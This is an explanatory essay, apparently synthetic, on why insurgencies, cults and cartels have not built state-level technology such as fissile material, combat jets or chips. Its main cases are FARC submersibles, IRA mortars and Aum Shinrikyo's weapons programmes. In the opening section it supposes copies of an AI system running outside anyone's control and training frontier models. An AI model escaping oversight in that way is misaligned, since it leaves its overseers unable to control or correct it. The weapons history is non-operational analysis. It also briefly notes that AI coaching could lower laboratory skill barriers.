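# Why no non-state group has reached state-level high technology, and whether frontier AI would be different

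## What have non-state groups built, and what has stayed out of reach?

Guerrilla armies, cults and drug traffickers have dug tunnels under guarded borders, built boats that run below the surface, fired home-made rockets, dropped explosives from small drones and, in one case, manufactured nerve agent. There is no public record of any such group enriching uranium, building a combat jet, putting a satellite into orbit or making an advanced computer chip. Researchers on terrorism and weapons proliferation have asked why for decades, mostly because they worry about how long this will last. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies with enormous computing facilities make the most capable AI systems, and some people who study AI risk worry that an outlawed group, or copies of an AI system running outside anyone's control, might one day build a comparable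 system. Whether the old limit would hold for AI depends on what has caused it, and the causes are hard to discuss until it is clear where the limit lies and whether it is a limit at all.

### Terms and a test

"Non-state group" here means an organisation that is not a government and acts outside the law of the states around it, such as an insurgency, terrorist organisation, armed cult or trafficking cartel. The term excludes lawful companies. "Outlawed actor" is a wider term for any actor, human or AI, that states would stop if they found it. State-level high technology is technology that so far only governments, or companies they protect, have produced repeatedly and at working quality. The ceiling is the observed upper limit on what non-state groups have made for themselves, which does not settle what they could make.

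A group has reached a technology if it makes the thing itself, repeatedly, and at working quality. Captured, purchased or donated equipment does not count, so a militia that drives captured tanks has not reached tank technology. But hardly anybody makes every part. Several countries that build combat jets buy the engines abroad, and the leading AI companies train on chips that other firms manufacture. A group therefore only has to do for itself the step that makes the technology hard. For a submarine, that step is building a hull that can dive and resurface under control, and the group may buy the diesel engine. For a nuclear weapon, it is producing the fissile material, the enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. A group that assembled a bomb from stolen material would have caused a catastrophe but would not have reached the technology in this sense. For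 an AI system, the step is training, and the group may buy the chips.

When people list what terrorists have "acquired", they most often forget to consider how well it works. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) separates the harmful agent (a toxic chemical, a microbe, a radioactive source) from the weapon, which combines the agent with a means of delivering it. States rarely develop an agent without a way to deliver it. For a non-state group, delivery is often the harder part, with additional technical obstacles and costs. A cult that has a flask of nerve agent but no good way to spread it is still far from having a state's chemical arsenal.

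### What groups have made for themselves

Many of the well-studied cases appear in *Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Security funded by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. The terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman organised the comparison. In the introduction, Ackerman (2016) writes that few people had compared such efforts systematically across actors, technologies and periods, although threat assessments depend on judging whether an adversary can carry out complex engineering. The case studies therefore share a set of framing questions. The six cases are the Provisional IRA's mortars, the chemical and nuclear programmes of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the submersibles of Colombia's FARC guerrillas, a radio network that the Los Zetas cartel ran across Mexico, the tunnels that Hamas dug from Gaza into Israel, and the nuclear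 smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Ackerman evidently uses "complex engineering" broadly, to cover digging, metalwork, boatbuilding, telecommunications and chemistry. The Khan network was a supply business, not an armed group, and it grew out of a state weapons programme.

FARC's boats are the clearest example of a group improving its technology. The authorities found the first known narco-submarine in 1993, at the height of a military-backed campaign against smuggling routes, according to Small Wars Journal, an online publication on irregular warfare. Another contributor to the journal describes a rough experimental craft of fibreglass and wood that could control its depth and direction but could not fully submerge, so aircraft could see it. It probably made less than 10 miles an hour. Traffickers then worked by trial and error until roughly 2004.

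Jacome's FARC case study (2016) follows the group over two decades, as it moved from disposable speedboats to reusable, fully submersible vessels that carry more than ten tons of cargo. FARC made each change in response to better detection. Jacome attributes this progress to a mixture of money, people, influence, safe havens and a culture of learning in *New study examines FARC's development of narco-submarines*, published by the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. FARC reached the cargo submersible by the test above, but not the modern naval submarine, which carries sensors and weapons and stays at sea for weeks. The US Navy bought its first submarine in 1900, about a century before FARC built its simpler vessels.

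The IRA's mortars are a similar case. Armies had used mortars in quantity since the First World War. The IRA went through more than a dozen numbered designs of its own, and in February 1991 it fired three bombs at 10 Downing Street while ministers were meeting inside. *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars* (Ackerman, 2016) attributes the start of the programme to tactical necessity, and its continuation to good organisation and access to materials, expertise and places to work.

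Hamas's tunnels also pass the test, though they were far more useful as shelter than for attack. START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas* reports that more than 30 ran into Israeli territory and that, in the two researchers' judgment, they had only limited success as a means of attack. *Earth, Sun, and Water* (2025), a commentary in Small Wars Journal, credits the tunnel system with enabling Hamas to sustain its longest war with Israel. Hamas has also made unguided rockets in Gaza since 2001. Their range was a few kilometres at first and grew considerably with Iranian help.

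Drones are harder to classify. In *On the Horizon* (Ackerman, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), a white paper for the US Defense Department, Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point treats the Islamic State's armed quadcopters as a real innovation. The group built a weapons system out of commercial components, scaled it up, and for a time strained states' ability to respond. But it contributed only adaptation and organisation, and bought the hard parts of a quadcopter, which are the motors, the batteries and the electronics that keep it level. It could use up-to-date technology it had not developed because companies had already turned that technology into a consumer product.

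Chemical weapons are the closest any non-state group has come to the kind of arsenal states keep. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 12 people and injured more than 1,000, according to Ackerman and Jacome. The Islamic State later used sulfur mustard, an older and less demanding agent, against Kurdish fighters. Yet Ackerman and Jacome find no unequivocal case of a non-state attack with a weapon of mass destruction, which they define as an attack whose casualties or damage exceed those of all but the largest conventional ones. Besides Tokyo, they name two near misses: the 1984 Bhopal chemical plant disaster, which some people attribute to sabotage, and a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. In each case, either the perpetrators' intent or the number of people harmed is in doubt. So a non-state group has made nerve agent in small amounts, but none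 has built a working chemical arsenal.

### What sponsors gave, and what nobody made

Non-state groups have mostly got their guided missiles from governments. The United States gave Afghan insurgents Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, hit an Israeli warship in 2006 with an anti-ship missile from Iran. The Houthi movement in Yemen displays missiles and long-range drones as its own products, but United Nations investigators have repeatedly traced the important components to Iran. The Houthis are close to being a state, since they hold Yemen's capital and govern millions of people, yet they still depend on Iran for the parts that are hard to make.

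No non-state group is known to have built anything more advanced than missiles. None is known to have produced fissile material or a nuclear weapon. Making fissile material, as opposed to stealing it, requires enriching uranium or chemically separating plutonium. Ackerman and Jacome report the expert view that these processes are "too complex, costly, and detectable" for any terrorist organisation known at the time to take on realistically. No group has built a combat jet. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, who came closest to having an air force, bombed government targets from light civilian aircraft. No group has built a satellite or a computer chip of the kind found in a phone.

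What non-state groups have seems to depend less on a technology's age than on how much specialised plant and how many specialised suppliers are needed to turn raw materials into a working product, and on whether someone already sells a product with those steps done. Submersibles and mortars fit the idea that groups lag behind states by some number of decades, but the other technologies do not. German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and a cult later managed to make it. Jet fighters entered combat in 1944 and the first bomb made with enriched uranium exploded in 1945, yet both are still out of reach for every group eighty years later. Armed quadcopters are far newer, and the Islamic State had hundreds.

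### What the comparison found

Comparing his six cases, Ackerman (2016) concludes that at least some groups "are capable of some genuinely impressive feats of engineering", even while security forces hunt them. He adds that success is not guaranteed and that every such effort will run into obstacles.

According to START's summary of the comparison, groups are most likely to attempt complex engineering when their strategic or tactical situation has changed, their existing technology cannot cope with the change, and they cannot get what they need from outside. This was arguably a key driver for the IRA, FARC and Los Zetas. Building is then roughly a last resort, after making do and buying. Some groups, however, want a technology for its own sake. Ackerman and Jacome describe the attachment of Aum Shinrikyo's leader to weapons of mass destruction as close to a fetish. START also found that the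 groups most likely to try and to succeed take risks, will commit substantial resources for a long time, and persevere after setbacks. They can do research and development through a specialised unit in a relatively secure place, and they already have the necessary expertise or can get it fairly easily.

Ackerman rightly calls these results hypotheses. There are only six cases, and the researchers chose them because the groups had attempted something ambitious. Comparing them is useful for seeing how far groups get and what the successful ones had in common. It is much weaker evidence of why groups stop where they do, because none of the six had all five traits, tried to build a jet engine and failed. Several of the traits are also somewhat hard to separate from success. For example, any group that ends up with a working submersible must have persevered after setbacks.

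Still, the profile is useful as a list of possible constraints. Long-term resources, expertise and a secure place to work are the things people cite when they explain why no group has gone further.

### Is the ceiling real?

The inventory may reflect how few groups have tried, rather than a limit on what they can build. A START page puts the average probability that a terrorist group pursues or uses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at 1 to 2 percent. The analysis behind the page covered 395 groups active between 1998 and 2005, of which 22, or about 5.6 percent, had used or pursued such weapons. START does not explain the difference, which might come from using a yearly rate or a wider population of groups. Both figures imply that most terrorist groups do not pursue these weapons.

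A University of Maryland database used by Ackerman and Jacome lists 517 cases since 1990 in which a non-state actor pursued or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chemical agents figure in 400 cases, biological agents in 107, radiological in 55 and nuclear in only 18, with some cases involving more than one type. Even if all 18 nuclear cases were serious, independent attempts and all failed, the record alone could not rule out a success rate that most people would find alarming. If each attempt had a 15 percent chance of working, 18 straight failures would still happen about one time in twenty. The true sample is smaller, since theft and black-market purchase are more tempting routes and few of the 18 cases can have been efforts to make fissile material from scratch. For combat jets and advanced chips, there may have been no attempts at all.

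This objection weakens the case a fair amount, though more for some items on the list than for others. Groups have tried chemical weapons hundreds of times with mostly crude results, so there is real evidence of a limit there. Any insurgency that faces helicopters wants anti-aircraft missiles, yet groups have overwhelmingly depended on sponsors and captured stocks for them. For the items at the top of the list, the case rests much more on engineering judgement than on a history of failure.

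START found that groups with many members, well-developed alliances and relatively strong economic ties to the wider world were more likely to pursue these weapons, while religious ideology and state sponsorship made no significant difference. One would expect roughly these groups to be best placed to succeed, so their failures are stronger evidence of the difficulty than failures by a random sample of groups would be. The difficulty also partly explains why few groups try, since leaders who understand what enrichment involves will usually spend their money on something else.

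Another worry is that some group has succeeded without anyone knowing. This has certainly happened in a small way with smuggling craft. The first known capture of a narco-submarine was in 1993, and there is no count of the boats that got through. A group can use a boat, a tunnel or a radio network while keeping it secret, but to coerce a government with a weapon it has to use the weapon or credibly threaten to. Producing fissile material takes a large, conspicuous industrial effort, which is part of why experts think no terrorist group could do it. A hidden chip factory is hard even to imagine, because so many outside firms would have to supply it. The worry is strongest for AI, because someone who had trained a capable model could profit from it for a long time without announcing it. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of absence for AI than for bombs.

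The third objection is that the sample leaves out non-state groups that won and became governments. The Chinese Communist Party was an insurgency through the 1930s and much of the 1940s, when its workshops made rifles, grenades and light mortars. It took power in 1949 and tested a nuclear device in 1964, with Soviet technical help for part of that time. Counted as one organisation, it went from hand grenades to nuclear weapons in about two decades. A sample limited to groups that are still outlawed excludes all such cases and tends to consist of groups that were too weak to win.

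But the Chinese Communist Party acquired nuclear weapons only after it took power. As far as is publicly known, no victorious insurgency reached state-level high technology before taking power, and those that reached it later had a territory, a tax base, universities and foreign trade. The claim about outlawed groups therefore still holds, and the pattern suggests looking at what governing provides. The limit comes from a group's situation rather than the kind of people in it, since the same leaders who lacked this technology as insurgents acquired it once they governed.

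### Hunted groups and protected companies

Private organisations can build high technology. SpaceX put its first rocket into orbit in 2008. Three firms, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, make nearly all of the most advanced logic chips, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI systems. None of these companies is a government, but each operates legally under one. They can sign contracts that courts enforce, borrow against future income, hire openly, order equipment from foreign suppliers and build factories at published addresses, expecting the police to protect them. An armed group or a cartel can do few of these things. The question is therefore why groups that states hunt have not reached the same level, and an explanation that applies equally to SpaceX must be wrong.

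Legal protection is not enough, however. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. About a dozen countries build combat jets, several of them only in partnership, and most governments could not make an advanced chip. Non-state groups may be limited partly because they are small and have little money, whether or not they are hunted. North Korea, a poor state with nuclear weapons, is a reason to doubt that size explains everything, but even a poor state is much richer than almost any insurgency. Separating the effect of being small from the effect of being hunted is a large part of the problem.

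### Where AI comes in

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that produces them. It starts from more or less random weights, feeds in data, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, adjusts every weight to make them slightly less wrong, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A group that copies someone else's weights, like a group that is given a missile, has the capability without having reached the technology. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. To add up computing power across different kinds of chip, they convert it into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision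 common in training. A thousand H100-equivalents running at full speed for a month would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps a third of that in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the level a group must reach changes over time, unlike the level needed to enrich uranium.

Five explanations for the ceiling are in circulation, and each makes a different prediction about AI:

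- High technology is capital-intensive, meaning that a builder must spend a great deal on plant and equipment before anything useful comes out, and outlawed groups cannot raise the money.
- The work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and pass on in person, and written instructions do not carry it.
- A product such as a jet engine or a chip needs hundreds of specialised suppliers, who will not knowingly sell to an outlaw and whom an outlaw cannot replace.
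- Factories and laboratories stay in one place and are hard to hide, so states find them and raid or bomb them.
- Groups lack a safe haven, a territory where they can work for years because the authorities cannot or will not remove them.

These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. Lack of money is the easiest to check, because a few outlawed groups have had a lot of it.

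## Are money and scientists enough?

Lack of money alone does not seem to explain why no non-state group has reached state-level high technology. The Manhattan Project was enormously expensive, but later weapons programmes cost far less, and some outlawed groups have been very rich. Aum Shinrikyo had perhaps a billion dollars, a few hundred members in its science department and a factory it had built to make nerve agent. Its record is the closest thing there is to an experiment on what those resources can do for an outlawed group.

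### What states paid and what groups take in

The United States spent about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945 on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, converts this to around $30 billion in 2012 dollars and notes that it was a little under 1 percent of American spending on the Second World War. Such conversions are imprecise, and Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on the conversion factor. Measured against the whole economy, the project cost nearly 1 percent of one year's US output, and the same share now would be more than $250 billion.

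Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium-enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $1.19 billion, including about half a billion dollars for each of two plants that used different methods. Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work, so the government hurried to build plants for several at once.

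A state can build nuclear weapons for much less if it starts later, works slowly and keeps the programme small, as South Africa did. Its government approved a bomb programme in the 1970s, developed its own enrichment process, and had six finished weapons when it gave them up around 1990. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993 and put its cost at 700 to 800 million rand, about $250 million at the exchange rate of the time and a little under $600 million in 2026 dollars. The true figure is probably higher, because the rand was worth roughly four times as many dollars in the late 1970s, when the government spent much of the money, and because de Klerk had reasons to make the programme sound modest.

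Figures for armed groups are even less reliable, because the groups publish no accounts and the people who estimate their income often have a reason to exaggerate it. The table compares some commonly cited estimates with figures for the two state programmes. The 2026 values are roughly adjusted for US consumer price inflation.

| | Reported figure | In 2026 dollars | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
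| Manhattan Project, total cost | $2 billion (1945) | $35–50 billion | Choice of price index |
| South African programme, total cost | About $250 million (1993) | $0.6 billion to perhaps $2 billion | Exchange rates, and what the government counted |
| Islamic State, income in 2014 | $1–1.9 billion | $1.4–2.6 billion | Much of it was one-off loot |
| Taliban, yearly income around 2020 | $0.3–1.6 billion | $0.4–2 billion | Size of the drug trade's share |
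| Sinaloa cartel, yearly revenue around 2012 | About $3 billion | About $4 billion | Guesswork from drug sales, before costs |
| Aum Shinrikyo, total assets in 1995 | $0.3–1 billion | $0.6–2.2 billion | Land values, and a very strong yen |

None of these groups could have paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $10 billion a year in today's money, or for a leading-edge chip factory, which costs $20 billion or more. Much of their revenue was also already committed. The Islamic State had to pay tens of thousands of fighters and run cities, and researchers at King's College London estimated that its income fell by about half in two years as it lost territory. So cost alone is enough to explain why no group has reached some of the technologies above the ceiling.

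Money is not enough for a small enrichment programme. A cartel that set aside a tenth of its revenue could cover even the high South African estimate in about five years, but that estimate leaves out what South Africa already had. The country had run an atomic energy board since the late 1940s, mined its own uranium, operated a US-supplied research reactor, and sent scientists abroad for training. De Klerk's figure covers only the cost of adding a bomb programme. An outlawed group would have to pay for the rest as well, if money could buy it.

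### Horowitz on money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military technology, a state or other actor needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. He calls these two requirements financial intensity and organisational capital, and the overall theory adoption-capacity theory. An actor that cannot afford the technology looks for an alternative, such as an ally that already has it.

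The money a military innovation requires and the organisational change it requires vary independently. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to fight in a new way, so few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but in Horowitz's scheme a military can own them without much reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to recruit and train people for attacks they will not survive, and older organisations with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, largely did not adopt it. A review in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi cites the Soviet navy as having the money but not the organisation, since it had funds and experts who had learned from Germany but could not build a carrier comparable to the American ones.

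Scholars disagree about how to measure organisational capital in a terrorist group. Horowitz uses the group's age, because he thinks old organisations are rigid. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, reply that the management research he draws on does not support this, and that size is the better proxy. Without an agreed measure, researchers could explain every failure after the event by saying that the group was badly organised.

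The theory also does not fully explain the ceiling. It treats money as the main barrier to nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the billion dollars or so that South Africa spent on its own. Horowitz also focuses mostly on whether armed forces adopt a new technology and learn to fight with it. Making the technology takes organisation too, but of a different kind. A group has to put the right specialist in charge, report failures honestly, and keep a team together long enough to learn from them. Aum had the money for this and had attracted the graduates.

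### A rich cult with its own laboratories

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek. Asahara at first preached that his followers would help avert a coming apocalypse. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. He then set out to bring the apocalypse about.

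Congressional staff went to Japan a few months after the Tokyo attack, and the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) is still one of the better descriptions of the cult's finances. Japanese officials put its assets at more than 100 billion yen, about $1 billion, while a glossary published with Bleek's report gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion. Members handed over their savings and houses. For $10,000 a month, the cult rented out headgear that was supposed to align the wearer's brain waves with Asahara's, and it sold his bath water at $20 a bottle. It ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, and Japanese officials concluded that it also made and sold illegal drugs.

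Asahara modelled Aum on the Japanese government, giving it about two dozen ministries and agencies. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, its Ministry of Science and Technology had more than 300 members, including skilled scientists. The ministry's head had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult's research facilities were better than his university's. Aum also tried to steal information it lacked, and its members broke into a laser laboratory at the electronics firm NEC and a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries factory.

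Aum was also a registered religion. Japanese law protected religious bodies so strongly that Aum could threaten to move into a town and take money to stay away. One community paid it $9.2 million. Bleek attributes the cult's relative impunity to this protection and to inept policing. By the end of 1989, its members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer, his wife and their infant son. Few outlawed groups have had such a comfortable base. Aum operated in a rich country and could order laboratory equipment by post.

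### Germs, nerve agent and uranium

The biological programme came first and failed completely. In 1990 cult members drove trucks around two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying what they believed to be botulinum toxin. Nobody fell ill. One member had slipped into a vat of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities.

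The cult started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. The following year members sprayed it from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential part of Tokyo. An earlier attempt had failed when the pump "spouted like a whale", as one of them later put it. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but tested them only after the subway attack two years later. The bacteria were a harmless strain used in vaccines. A second attempt with botulinum, also in 1993, harmed nobody either. The glossary with Bleek's report counts six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed, and twelve chemical attacks.

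The chemical programme killed people. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory that housed the judges in a land dispute involving the cult. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, counts eight dead there, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in the Tokyo subway attack of March 1995. The injury count covers everyone who later received compensation, which partly explains why other sources give much lower numbers. Members also attacked three people with VX, another nerve agent, and killed one of them in Osaka in December 1994. Bleek writes that the cult's assassination attempts with agents other than sarin never succeeded, but a court convicted Asahara of the Osaka killing, among other crimes.

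These attacks used small batches. The cult also wanted to make sarin on a much larger scale, and its own engineers designed a plant called Satyan 7, in a village at the foot of Mount Fuji, to produce it on close to a military scale. They disguised the plant as a shrine to the Hindu god Shiva and fitted it with first-rate equipment from ordinary commercial suppliers, but it never worked properly.

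By one account, the cult shut the plant down after an accident in the summer of 1994 and spent the autumn trying, without success, to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to get it running. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the cult had "nearly completed" the plant, had loaded raw materials and was operating it to make sarin until late December 1994. Both accounts can be true if the cult spent the autumn trying to restart the plant. They agree that it was idle when police searched the cult's buildings in the days after the Tokyo subway attack. Members had hurriedly made the sarin for the attack in a laboratory, because sympathisers in the armed forces had warned them that a raid was coming.

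Aum's nuclear programme barely began. In VICE's *A Doomsday Cult Bought This Farm to Build Weapons of Mass Destruction*, former member Naruhito Noda says the leaders started talking about nuclear weapons in 1993. He says that because Japan has hardly any uranium, they bought a farm in Australia, where they had heard there was plenty. They hoped to enrich it with lasers, a method that the richest states had not brought into industrial use. They also asked to meet Russia's energy minister to discuss buying a warhead, and he turned them down. Eurasia Review's *Aum Shinrikyo In Pursuit Of Nuclear Weapons* reports that congressional investigators believed the cult had recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists, but nothing came of that either. As far as anyone has established, Aum never enriched any uranium, and it went back to chemical weapons.

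### The case for missing skill

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the cult's laboratories. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of the same project, so his report is not an independent check on it. Before these interviews, nobody seems to have questioned members in detail about the biological work, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical programme, which had killed people.

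When Danzig presented the findings, he said that making a chemical agent is close to what a trained chemist already does, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" that nobody in Aum had (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained as a virologist, and viruses and bacteria call for different laboratory habits. He could read the literature, but he lacked the tacit knowledge that comes from years at the bench with someone who knows how a bacterial culture goes wrong. Bleek considers the failure overdetermined, because if Aum had solved any one of its problems, another would probably have caused the programme to fail.

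Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has made the most general version of this argument. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with American and Soviet weapons scientists, argues that biological weapons programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, "whatever the magnitude of investment". Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so skill matters more than it does with metal or chemicals. Amesh Adalja, a physician who gives talks on biological threats, reviewed the book in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015). He writes that audiences regularly ask him why nobody has carried out a large biological attack if the weapons are so easy to make. His own answers had never satisfied him, but he found Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's convincing.

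Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skill spreads or stalls depending on conditions inside and outside a programme, according to a summary in a roundtable published by ISSF. The internal conditions include how managers divide the work, whether they run the place on trust or by fear, and whether specialists from different fields can understand one another. The external ones include foreign help, the priority that political leaders give the work, and the available resources. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy all hindered the spread of skill. In an earlier journal article, she adds that the same factors constrain small programmes, including Aum's, and that they weigh more heavily on covert ones, because people who must hide their work cannot talk freely to colleagues who might correct them. If she is right, an outlawed group has a harder time learning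 than a legal laboratory does, and a bigger budget does not remove that disadvantage.

Her evidence explains why weapons programmes were slow and wasteful better than it explains any limit on what they could achieve. Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published* quotes a New Scientist review of her book, which concludes that failure was the key feature of the five main programmes, despite spending in the billions. Whether they failed depends on the standard used. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and fell short of its planners' hopes, but it produced biological weapons in quantity, as did the American one before President Nixon ended it in 1969. These two large, protected states overcame the problem of skill at great expense over decades, whereas Aum had five years and a tiny biological team.

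### The case for bad leadership

In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, the case study of Aum in Ackerman's comparison, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) argue instead that Aum was rich but was held back by "unchecked fantastical thinking", the constraints of its ideology and a capricious leader.

There is plenty of evidence for this view. Members of Aum Shinrikyo were fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles wide that would focus sunlight on the earth from space. Several went to the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to read about machines that cause earthquakes. The cult took up and dropped projects on Asahara's whim, and its buyers and scientists did not work on any technical problem for long. Danzig's team found that leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, so the one person who could redirect money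 was the least likely to hear that something had failed. After years of biological failures, he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their effort, a conclusion consistent with what he had been told.

Yet the same leader, with the same fantasies, oversaw both the chemical and the biological programme, and only the chemical one produced anything lethal. Leadership alone therefore cannot explain the difference, but the skills of the people running each programme can. The man in charge of the sarin had trained in organic chemistry, and the man in charge of the anthrax had trained in the wrong branch of microbiology. The chemical programme also failed where its members' skills ran out. A young organic chemist can make a small amount of a compound in a laboratory, but running a chemical plant safely takes experienced process engineers.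 Aum seems to have had none, and its search for Russian ones in 1994 suggests that its leaders had by then understood the need for them.

However, the missing skill was partly a result of how Asahara ran the cult, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework would predict. Aum recruited on university campuses, had members with medical and biochemistry degrees, and ran a hospital. It could surely have looked harder for a bacteriologist, or moved Endo aside after the fiasco of 1990. It kept him because he belonged to the inner circle of roughly a dozen people who knew what the work was for, and a group that commits murder has good reason to keep that circle small. The two explanations also address somewhat different efforts, since Nehorayoff and her colleagues write about the nuclear and chemical programmes, while the argument from tacit knowledge rests mainly on the biological one. For the nuclear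 programme, "fantasy" seems to me too weak a word, and skill hardly mattered because the cult gave up before it reached any stage at which a lack of skill could have stopped it.

Police pressure also disrupted the work. Danzig's team called the Japanese pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but occasional arrests and visits made the leaders shelve their weapons programmes several times. In 1990 they gave up their first set of facilities because they feared a raid. Repeatedly dismantling a laboratory makes it hard to build up practical skill.

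### How much one strange case can prove

Bleek warns against generalising from Aum, and notes that its troubles came as much from bungling as from the inherent difficulty of biological weapons. A future group might be more competent. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Muir, 1999) concluded from the same events that a non-state group can make chemical and biological agents. Muir was right about chemical agents. *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Elam, Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda* (Maurus, Ortiz and Haytasingh, 2013), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, calls Aum arguably the most successful group in this field, which shows how little such groups have achieved.

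Aum shows that a billion dollars and a few hundred science recruits are not enough to guarantee success, but a single case cannot show how often such a group would fail. It is also a poor test of what money can do, because Aum did not run out of it. Bleek says that the cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, which is a small part of what it owned. According to Japanese press reports, it paid a Taiwanese company about $300 million over three years for computers and parts, presumably mostly to stock its shops. No group has yet put most of a billion dollars into one weapon for ten years. The police also stopped Aum's program early, and with another two years the cult might have got its plant working.

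Sober leaders mostly leave such weapons alone, and groups that want them for their own sake, as the cult did, are likely to be odd in ways that make them bad at building them. If that is right, non-state groups have fallen short partly because of who tries. This is not very reassuring, because one capable fanatic could be the exception. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a series of bizarre, unproductive groups are the empty chambers and a capable group is eventually the loaded one.

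Evidence from less exotic groups can partly offset the problem of relying on a single case. FARC and the IRA, both in Ackerman's comparison, had nothing like Aum's supply of graduates and still got better at building. They worked on things that their own people could learn by building, breaking and rebuilding, and their leaders wanted results that either worked or visibly failed. If a submersible sank, its builders knew at once that something was wrong. Aum's biologists sprayed a city, saw nothing happen, and had no good way to find out what had gone wrong. This kind of feedback probably matters as much as degrees do, and money can buy it only indirectly, by paying for tests.

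### What Aum's money bought

Aum was much better at buying equipment than at using it to make things, even something as familiar as a rifle. The cult bought a surplus Soviet military helicopter, land on two continents, computer-controlled machine tools and laboratory equipment that impressed a trained chemist. In 1994 it set out to make 1,000 copies of the AK-74, a Soviet assault rifle that had been in service for two decades. More than 100 members worked on the project, according to Japanese police statements relayed by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They machined many parts and assembled some rifles, but far fewer than 1,000, before the police arrived.

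The cult could also recruit graduates, and graduates with good equipment were enough to make a chemical agent in small amounts. But it lacked the experience people gain by doing the same job under someone who already knows it. States mostly get this experience by hiring from an existing industry or weapons programme, as the Manhattan Project did when it had large chemical companies build and run its plants. An AI system that could coach a beginner through laboratory work might lower this barrier, depending on how much of the skill can be put into words.

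Nearly everything Aum bought came from firms that saw it as an ordinary customer, usually a company or a hospital that belonged to a legal religion. It failed to get things that nobody sold openly, such as a warhead or a team of weapons engineers, even though it had as much money to offer as almost any outlaw in history.

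## Can a group buy its way around missing industry?

Aum ordered machine tools and laboratory equipment like any other customer, but a factory that makes something difficult depends on much more than its machines. The turbine blades in a fighter's engine, for example, work in gas hotter than the metal's melting point. One firm supplies the alloy, another the furnace that casts the blades, another the machines that drill their cooling holes, and another the scanners that find flaws too small to see. The machines wear and drift out of adjustment, so their makers send engineers to repair and recalibrate them for years after the sale. All these firms have suppliers of their own. The supply chain for an advanced computer chip is longer still, and only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns.

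An outlawed group cannot buy its way around missing industry. The maker of a specialised furnace may have a few dozen customers worldwide and know most of them, so it will notice an order from a stranger. It often also needs a government licence to export. A group that does get the machine cannot ask the maker to repair it, and cannot easily make replacement parts, because that would take the supplier's tools, materials and trained staff.

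### Why copying has become harder

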